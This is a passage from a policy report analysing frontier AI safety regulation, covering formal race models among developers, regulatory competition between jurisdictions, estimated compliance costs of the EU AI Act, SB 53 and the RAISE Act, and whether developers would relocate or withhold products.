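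American environmental lawyers argued about this long before AI. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article, cites Richard Stewart's 1977 argument that when individual states refuse to adopt high environmental standards, the result is a tragedy of the commons, where each state's sensible choice damages something they all share. It also cites Peter Swire's 1996 warning that state competition would cause serious failures in environmental law if the federal government repealed its own standards. Unlike American states, countries have no federal government that can bind them all, so they have to rely on treaties or on each other's self-interest.

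### Racing to the precipice

Companies face a similar problem among themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of it, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
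3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e. The number e measures "enmity": at e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases lowering safety only adds a risk of ε. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

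With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If two teams with e = 1 learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

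Armstrong and colleagues did not model a law, but their model can easily include one. A law that forces every team to choose s = 1 lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins, and the disaster risk is zero.

More surprisingly, a rule that binds only one team can make the other team more careful. Suppose that, with μ = 1 and e = 1, one of the two teams has a legal duty to choose s = 1 and the other knows this. The free team now wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2). That payoff is highest when s is about 0.82, compared with the 0.5 the team chose before. The free team chooses more safety because it can now win more often without cutting corners. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The regulated team's chance of winning drops from one half to one third, so its government was right to expect it to fall behind.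 But its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because its own AI is now safe when it wins.

This result depends on the assumption that losing is no worse than a disaster. A government that would rather risk a disaster than let its rival win would reach a different answer. The model also leaves out the public and everything that happens after the first success.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players in the 90% group would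 act more safely than those in the 60% group, but found no significant difference. In later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, which fits the calculation above, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The behaviour of volunteers in a game is also weak evidence of how a board of directors or a cabinet will behave.

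### When a safety rule does harm

In Armstrong's model, delay does no harm, so more safety is always better for the group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which regulation can be necessary, pointless or harmful. Two teams race through a series of development steps towards a large prize. Precautions lower a safe team's payoff at each step. Unsafe teams skip them and move s times as fast, but lose everything with probability p. Over time, teams copy those that are doing well.

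In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe teams reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it with probability 1 − p. Safe development is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

The teams may still not choose safety. They settle on it only if it has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one, with the same adjustment for speed and risk. Safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

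If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

- Above 78%, the danger frightens the teams into being safe, so a rule is unnecessary.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if both were safe, but they race anyway. A rule helps.
- Below 33%, speed is worth the risk to both teams, and a rule that slows them does harm.

When the prize is a long way off, profits along the way matter more, and teams may settle on safe development even though taking more risks would leave them better off. Closer monitoring can then lower their welfare. In a short race, adding more teams widens the range of conditions in which regulation helps and eliminates the range in which teams choose safety by themselves.

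This is the strongest theoretical case against regulating a race before understanding it. But the finding that a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable depends on measuring welfare by what the racing teams receive. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt several racers, but they leave out losses to bystanders. Suppose the public also loses ten times what the team loses in each setback. Unsafe development is then better only if 1.5(1 − 11p) > 1, which lowers the 33% threshold to about 3%. The model may be a fair guide to products whose failures mostly hurt the company that sells them, but most of the loss from the catastrophic risks that frontier safety rules address would fall on other people.

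### Why a promise changes little

A voluntary commitment leaves a company with almost the same incentives as before. Suppose skipping a promised set of tests would save a developer $50 million, outsiders would find out one time in five, and the scandal would cost the developer $100 million in business. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer gains $30 million on average by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise would make financial sense only if the scandal cost more than $250 million or discovery were much more likely.

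Buyers can put some of the pressure on developers to make AI safe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and collective behaviour, points out that most race models assume the winner takes everything, whereas the pace of AI also depends on how far users trust it. A hospital that doubts a model can refuse to use it. Investors can withhold money if they fear lawsuits, and legislators can threaten a law. But buyers mostly punish failures that hurt them. A bank has a strong reason to care whether a model leaks its data, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

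Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, extended the earlier race model to let teams promise to act safely. Teams that refused faced no penalty. If a team promised and then cheated, the other team or an outside institution could punish it by slowing it down. This arrangement protected useful risk-taking when the danger was low and increased safety when the teams would otherwise have raced against their common interest. It also worked without a regulator having to know the level of risk beforehand.

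The promises in the model work because someone punishes a breach, so the paper supports voluntary commitments, as this report defines them, less than its title suggests. California's SB 53 also punishes broken promises, but it requires large developers to make them.

The newest industry promise has no such penalty. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord does allow that turning these steps into law may later make sense, so the threat of legislation remains.

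Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a model of three competing laboratories to estimate what such promises can do. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each one counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Each also gains better odds of commercial leadership by arriving early. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least

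Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. For an industry acting as one, it is only 0.25%.

In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common limit on research speed cuts it to 6%. If one laboratory slows to that limit alone, its rivals slow only part of the way and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common limit achieves. A mutual promise to go slowly would not last, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

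Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. The common limit still cuts a starting risk of 25% to about 4%. Comparing one company's restraint with everyone's is more informative than any single figure.

The comparison is also with a much stronger rule than the ones now in force. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 limits how fast a company does research. Gan notes that writing the accord's audits into law would still let each laboratory set its own speed. The model therefore supports transparency laws less than it supports a binding limit on speed, which the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government impose.

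### The race to the bottom and the California effect

If governments behave like the two countries at x = 4, they may enter a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its standards to attract business until they all have weaker rules than they want. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that scholars took the idea from American company law. A company could register in any state and do business in all the others, so states relaxed their rules to win registration fees, and Delaware won by offering the rules that managers liked best.

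In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, the California effect, in which strict standards can spread through trade. A company that wants to sell in a large, rich market has to meet that market's strict rules. Once it has adapted its products, it may want its own government to adopt the same standard, because making one version is cheaper than making two and because domestic competitors that have not adapted will struggle.

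Which pattern appears depends first on whether a company can escape a rule by moving. A company that moved its registration to Delaware could still sell in every other state, so it lost little by moving. A company that leaves California or the EU still has to follow the local rules on anything it sells there. It can escape them only by giving up the market, which makes sense if compliance costs more than the market is worth. In the two-country game, a rule on sales keeps x small as long as the market is valuable enough.

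The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend on where a company offers a model, so they follow the California pattern. A limit on training runs inside one country would be closer to the Delaware case, because a company could train its model abroad and sell it in that country unless the law also covered imported models.

Whether a strict rule spreads to other markets also depends on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. A company can switch off a feature for European users fairly cheaply, but once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it has the results for every market. Frontier safety tests should therefore spread more easily than rules about particular features. Even so, the California effect is weaker if the strict standard adds more cost than a company saves by following only one standard. Vogel and Kagan take this condition from Miles Kahler.

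Kahler also pointed out that countries with large markets do not always want strict rules. In finance and telecommunications, rich countries such as the United States may prefer looser standards and export those instead. The same could happen with AI, because the United States is a huge market and home to most leading developers. If Washington pressed its trading partners to relax their rules, the size of the US market could lead to lower standards.

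A race to the bottom also requires that companies can move cheaply. Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, expected downward pressure mainly where products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, countries differ significantly, and companies lose little by abandoning old sites or setting up new ones. Frontier AI fits this description only partly, because a developer can rent computing power abroad but cannot easily move a research team or a data centre it has already built.

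By 2002, studies had found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies located. But Vogel and Kagan warned that such findings do not rule out a "political drag effect", in which governments avoid stricter rules because they fear losing competitiveness, whether or not the fear is justified. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

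## What frontier safety rules cost developers

A government that avoids a safety rule for fear of losing competitiveness is assuming that the rule would be expensive. For a frontier developer, the expense has five parts:

- Staff: the lawyers, compliance officers and engineers who turn legal duties into procedures.
- Evaluations: the people and compute needed to test a model, and the fees of outside evaluators.
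- Documentation: safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and the records behind them.
- Delay: the time during which a company has a finished model and cannot sell it.
- Diverted attention: the hours that senior researchers spend on approvals when they could be doing research.

The first three show up in a company's accounts. The last two mostly do not, and they could easily be larger.

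Only the costs that a rule adds count against it, and developers already do much of the required work for their own reasons. A model that leaks customers' data, for example, is bad for business regardless of the law. But it is hard to know what a company would have spent without the law, because it may have started some of its tests in expectation of one and might drop them if it stopped expecting one.

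### Estimates as a share of spending

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) contains an early estimate, which the policy nonprofit made while EU negotiators were still arguing over the Act. It chose the toughest text then on the table, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, and added up three costs for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations:

1. Five extra staff for three months, on top of the testers the company already employed. At San Francisco salaries, including two researchers on about €425,000 a year, this came to €362,500.
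2. Outside evaluation, at about €101,000. The assumptions allowed for a second evaluation after the model failed the first.
3. Technical documentation and a quality management system, at €360,000.

Compliance costs totalled a little over €800,000, or 1.34% of the €61 million needed to build such a model. For a model a hundred times larger, compliance costs rose to about €1.4 million and the investment to €2 billion, so the share fell to 0.07%. For GPT-4, the share was 0.22%.

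These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They cover the cost of complying with a draft article that never became law, were made before any technical standards existed, and leave out the cost of delay. They also compare compliance costs with the full purchase price of the chips, although a company can reuse the chips for its next model. If only a fifth of the hardware bill were assigned to GPT-4, the compliance share would rise from 0.22% to about 0.8%. The Future Society argued for stricter rules in the same document, but the salaries it assumed and its use of the harshest draft raised the estimate. The true cost would have to be at least ten times the estimate to look alarming for a large developer.

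The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar estimate for American laws two years later, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He started from two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a laboratory to do the same work in-house. He put the cost of training a model such as GPT-6 at $25 billion or more, so the testing would add at most 0.1%. People who had worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, so he raised his estimate to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for third-party audits and checks on where chips are located, which he expected to be demanded next.

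Alexander's $25 billion is probably too high for the cost of a single model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that put individual training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a programme costs $500 million, $25 million of testing is 5% of it. But a developer's position in a race depends on everything it spends on research, including experiments and failed runs. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports from one frontier laboratory's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that share holds for Anthropic, it spends about $29 billion a year on research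 and other internal work. Testing at $25 million would be 0.09% of that, and four rounds a year would be 0.3%, so Alexander's percentage looks about right for a whole company.

No developer appears to have published what it has spent on complying with the EU's Code or with SB 53, so all of these numbers are informed guesses about the parts of the cost that are easiest to count.

### Turning money into time

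Percentages are hard to judge in a race, where what matters is how far behind a developer falls. Suppose a rule adds a share c to the cost of training, so that the same budget buys 1/(1 + c) as much compute. If frontier training compute grows g-fold a year, the developer reaches any given scale later by

365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g) days.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 2% cost is equivalent to a delay of about five days, and a 10% cost to about 25. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens both delays slightly. That growth may slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and if training compute slowed to that rate, both delays would be longer.

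| Added cost of training | Days lost at 2.5-fold growth | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 7.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 38 | 25 | 22 |

A developer that always pays 2% more stays four or five days behind where it would have been, and the lag does not grow from year to year. Gan's model gives a similar result. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so losing 2% of research compute slows research by only about 1%. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan also assumes, that delays a year's progress by about three days.

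A fixed wait before release delays developers much more. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute rises by 14% in 30 days, so a 30-day review sets a developer back as much as a 14% increase in the price of training would. That is nearly seven times the delay from Alexander's full 2%. American environmental reviews are an extreme case of a long delay with a small direct cost. The average federal review costs between $250,000 and $2 million, which is little for a major project, but takes 1,675 days, according to figures collected in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026).

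A 30-day review may set a developer back by less than 30 days, however, because it can overlap with the company's own final tests. While it waits, the company can use the model internally and keep training the next one, so it loses a month of sales but much less than a month of research. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes a fixed wait. The 30 days in Trump's 2026 order are a maximum for developers who volunteer, while the approval that the MONITOR Act would require could take more or less time depending on how well the regulator is staffed. In designing such a system, the deadline for the regulator's answer matters more than the fee.

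### What the budgets leave out

Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company cannot confine safety work to a separate budget. Once engineers need approvals from evaluators and lawyers, the whole organisation takes longer to try things, and speed matters most if AI systems begin improving themselves. His example is Facebook, where around 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. Krishnan thinks the strain on the business is far greater than the department's 2.5% share of staff. He also doubts that the young researchers whom laboratories compete for would want to work under more compliance requirements.

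Krishnan does not measure the strain, and Facebook's lawyers handle far more than safety rules. His point about recruitment is anecdotal, and a commenter on his essay countered that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted AI built with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. But Krishnan's central claim matches what laboratory staff told Alexander, who multiplied his own estimate by ten because of it. The two men disagree about the multiplier. If it were a hundred, the cost would be 10% of training and the delay about three weeks, and for every dollar spent on tests the company would lose another $99 to friction. A law that made researchers wait for permission before each large experiment might cause that much friction, but it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework could. Krishnan says that most of the rules under discussion do not yet seem likely to turn the United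 States into another Brussels.

Will Rinehart of AEI argues that official estimates are too low even for the paperwork. One of his examples is a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that developers of the most advanced models report every quarter. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and said this estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, asked for reports once or twice a year instead. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280.

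He used a similar method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) to estimate that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The version of the bill he assessed required regular outside audits, which the final law does not.

Chatbots' guesses are not evidence of what companies spend. They also don't show a consistent bias, since they differ fourfold and one is below the government's own figure. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic". A 2018 Government Accountability Office review of official paperwork estimates gives him better support, but the large errors it found went in both directions. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

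If the highest RAISE figure is right and every hour costs $395, the highest contractor rate that Rinehart quotes, the first year would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual compute spending. Even if official estimates were several times too low, the cost of the paperwork would still be trivial for a company of that size.

Rinehart's multibillion-dollar estimates are for other kinds of rules. California's requirements on privacy risk assessments and automated decisions could cover 52,326 businesses. His preferred estimates of their cost over ten years are $8–12 billion for the risk assessments and $31–49 billion for the automated-decision requirements. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), he put the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. These costs may be good reasons to oppose rules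 on AI applications, but the totals are large because so many ordinary businesses would have to comply, whereas a frontier safety rule reaches a handful of developers.

### The 590,000 hours

A widely repeated example of regulatory burden in AI comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* opens with the 590,000 hours that Meta's engineers spent complying with the act, which it equates to 355 full-time engineers for a year. ITIF names the law correctly but presents the hours as a loss to AI.

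Meta's compliance report (2024) says that the company needed more than 590,000 hours of engineering and technical work to change its products and services, and that over 11,000 employees took part. Rebuilding products costs far more than reporting on them. A frontier rule that forced developers to redesign their models could cost them as much as Meta's changes did, but a duty to publish a framework or report an incident is unlikely to.

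Large companies do have to obey all these laws at once. Meta also assembled a team of more than 1,000 people for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, according to its progress report on that law (2024). People who understand both the law and the engineering are scarce, so each new law may pull them from more useful work than the last one did. Rules also tend to accumulate, as Krishnan says happened in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. O'Keefe and Frazier cite nuclear power, where quality requirements have added an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel.

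How much another frontier law adds to developers' costs depends on how far it repeats existing ones. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier draft, argues that a company already complying with similar laws in New York and Michigan would pay very little extra to comply with California's. The remaining differences between California's and New York's laws are modest, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York has a registration programme and exempts universities, California protects whistleblowers, and the two states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, though a developer can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Most of the patchwork that Krishnan lists consists of rules on discrimination, deepfakes and requiring chatbots to identify themselves. That is a good argument for coordinating those laws, but it gives little reason to reject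 a frontier rule in particular.

### Small firms

Compliance has fixed costs, so it is a greater burden for small companies. In The Future Society's results, the share at 10²⁴ calculations is almost twenty times the share at 10²⁶. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two higher figures that critics of the AI Act often quote: up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. A €400,000 bill could lead a start-up to abandon a €2 million product. But much of that cost would come from the rules on high-risk applications. According to The Future Society's summary, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of a quality management system for a high-risk application at about €330,000.

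Frontier AI laws include thresholds meant to spare small firms. California and New York reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU relies on compute alone, which gets cheaper over time. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a training run of 10²⁶ calculations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers proposed that threshold in 2023. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since. At that rate, the same run would cost about $30 million in 2026, and one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost only about $3 million.

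The Future Society estimated that compliance for a model of that size would cost nearly €1 million. Salaries and experiments would add a good deal to the $3 million, so compliance would be less than a third of the full cost, but no longer negligible. The objection about small firms is therefore weak against the American state laws and increasingly strong against the European threshold, unless the EU raises the threshold or adds a revenue test.

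### A dilemma for defenders of voluntary commitments

People who prefer voluntary commitments often say both that leading developers already take serious precautions and that a law requiring precautions would hold them back. A law that makes companies' existing promises binding should cost them little if they keep those promises, so a high cost would probably mean that they don't.

Several companies have more or less accepted that frontier safety rules require what they already do. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law formalised practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in an interview carried by WUSF (2025) that his bill was largely based on commitments the companies had already made, and would stop them from backsliding. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling,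 Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks and model reports of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures in the Code's third draft.

A passage in a policy does not prove that anyone follows it, and the researchers said they were not assessing compliance. The evidence on broken promises is also limited. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* says only that laboratories sometimes fall behind their safety commitments. Dozens of companies signed the finished Code, which shows that they preferred it to the other ways of selling in Europe, but they may still have found it expensive. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, therefore went too far when they took the signatures as proof that the industry's complaints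 had always been a lie.

Defenders of voluntarism have three replies.

One cost is legal risk. A company that keeps its promise 99 times out of 100 can still be fined for the one failure, and it will hire lawyers to avoid that. How much this risk matters depends on the penalty. Under SB 53, ten maximum fines in a year would total $10 million, about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual compute spending. Under the AI Act, even a 1% yearly chance of the maximum fine would cost a company with $10 billion in turnover an average of $3 million a year, before lawyers' fees. Such a company could dislike the statute even if it sincerely intended to follow the Code.

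A second reply is that companies need to be free to revise their safety commitments. Safety research moves quickly, and a company that has to defend every change to a regulator may stick with an outdated test or promise less in the first place. Anthropic now has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go further than the law. This division could be sensible, but it could also tempt a less scrupulous company to put vague statements in the binding document and its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one. The danger is greatest under laws like SB 53, which let companies write the commitments that the state then enforces. A regulator could reduce it by setting minimum requirements for the framework's content, though this would give companies less flexibility.

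The third reply is that legislators may turn a reasonable practice into a badly worded rule. Rinehart asked why the original RAISE bill required five years of testing records from companies with working safety protocols, and why a model that had passed an independent audit also had to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. New York later rewrote the bill to follow California's more closely. So the objection had some merit against that draft, but amending the bill was a better answer than having no law.

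The dilemma also applies only to laws that copy what companies have promised. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California left several of SB 1047's heavier duties out of SB 53, including safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A company that had never promised annual audits could oppose them as too expensive without contradicting itself. The same is true of government approval before release or a limit on the pace of research.

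If a law costs almost nothing because companies already do what it says, it also changes almost nothing, which is a problem for supporters of binding rules. Bores's answer, that the law prevents backsliding, is a good one, but it means that the cost will not always be low. Suppose a company would spend $25 million on tests with or without a law. If tougher competition later made it want to cut that to $5 million and the law prevented the cut, the incremental cost would rise from zero to $20 million because the law would now be changing what the company does. Supporters therefore cannot treat the original zero as permanent.

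### Waiting until AI can do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over AI regulation, propose a way to keep compliance costs down. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as testing other models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now with what they call an automatability trigger, so that the rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying.

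Their example is a bill against exporting, without authorisation, the weights of certain models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model falls into that category currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. Under the sample wording, the law would start one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test existed which

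- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

The figures are placeholders, but the design is attractive because a trigger limits the cost of compliance for every firm, whereas a compute threshold only limits which firms pay it. With a trigger, software companies can also expect customers for such a test. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will have to automate compliance in any case, because human experts will not be able to check systems that are so large and change so often.

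O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that models may learn to help with pathogens before anyone builds a good enough test. The law would then not be in effect when people most needed it. They also warn that someone could use the test to train a model to be more dangerous. Their wording leaves the decision to the secretary's "reasonable discretion", so an administration that disliked the law could put off the finding for years.

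A trigger makes the most sense where the tests are expensive and the regulated firms are small. Companies that spend billions can already afford the paperwork a transparency law requires, so there is much less reason to delay one for them. Automation also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as O'Keefe and Frazier's example of a six-month ban on distributing a new model's weights.

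## Whether developers move away or withhold products

A company that dislikes a safety rule can comply or try to escape it. There are three ways to escape:

- Moving its headquarters or legal registration. The old location may lose tax revenue and prestige, but the engineers can stay where they are.
- Moving research or training. This is usually a bigger loss, because skilled jobs or data centres go with it.
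- Refusing to sell in the regulated place. Customers there lose a product, even if every employee stays put.

People who warn that regulation will "drive AI abroad" often don't say whether they expect developers to move away or to withhold products. The difference matters because moving does almost nothing to help a developer escape the frontier safety rules enacted so far.

### What triggers each law

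The EU AI Act's duties on models depend on where the model is sold, and *Article 2* exempts research, testing and development before release. A laboratory in Paris that sold only to Americans would therefore have no duties under the Act's rules on models, while one in Texas that sold to Parisians would have all of them. Privacy law still applies to research done in Europe, but the AI Act gives developers no reason to move their researchers elsewhere.

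California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, sets a compute threshold but doesn't specify where a developer must be located. A court would need some link between the company and the state, but selling to Californians would normally be enough. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would therefore escape little of the law except its whistleblower protections, which Kodama and Chen describe as covering employees based in California.

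The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is narrower, applying only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. A developer could escape the law only by both stopping its work on frontier models in New York and cutting off its customers there.

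| | Move the headquarters | Move research and training | Stop selling there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No escape | No escape | Escape |
| California SB 53 | No escape | No escape | Hard to enforce if the company has no other link to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | No escape | No escape while the company sells there | Escape only if it also develops and operates no frontier model there |

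Taxes work differently, because a founder can avoid a state's income tax by moving to another state. Executives may also leave because they expect worse laws to follow, or because they want friendlier officials. But a company that wants to avoid the duties in these three laws has to give up customers.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He worried that a draft of the law might class ChatGPT as high-risk. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that legislators would not be blackmailed (The Decoder, 2023).

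Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). OpenAI announced a Dublin office in September 2023 and later added offices in Paris and Munich. It signed the Code of Practice in 2025.

The final Act does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, an outcome OpenAI had lobbied for in 2022, according to a June 2023 report in *Time*. But Altman withdrew his threat long before negotiators agreed on the final text, so the better law probably doesn't explain why OpenAI stayed. The threat looks more like a bargaining position than a plan, though it could still have influenced the law.

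### The warnings over SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, warning that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

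Of Lofgren's two possibilities, incorporating elsewhere would not have let a company avoid the bill, which would still have applied to companies that served Californians. Wiener made this point when he called talk of companies fleeing a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). Withholding models from Californians would have avoided the bill, but the company would have lost a market of about 39 million people, including many of its most enthusiastic users.

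The consultancy Encina Advisors made the most specific forecast. It concluded that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries would shut down or move away, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which publishes CalChamber Alert, led the business coalition against the bill.

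The figures it published show what California had but give little indication of what the state would lose. One AI-related sector employed 111,259 people in 2023 and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The state would lose about $19 million a year if 1% of that tax base left, and $930 million if half did. The published summary gives no basis for choosing between those numbers. The sector also included 3,496 establishments, nearly all of which would never have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

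Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention companies leaving. He objected that the bill:

- singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security;
- ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions;
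- might curtail useful innovation;
- did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's case for the veto therefore included concerns about innovation but not about relocation. He even wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. But a veto message gives the reasons a governor wants to defend in public, and the warnings Newsom had heard from several members of Congress may have influenced him more than he acknowledged.

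The threats continued after the veto. A *Los Angeles Times* article carried by Magzter reports that technology companies threatened in 2025 to leave California unless its politicians backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the threats worked and that politicians weakened or dropped several safeguards. The article's main example is a bill on companion chatbots for children, which is not a frontier safety rule. Still, it shows how a threat to leave can influence legislation without being carried out, and legislators who give in never learn whether the companies would have left.

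### What developers did under the new rules

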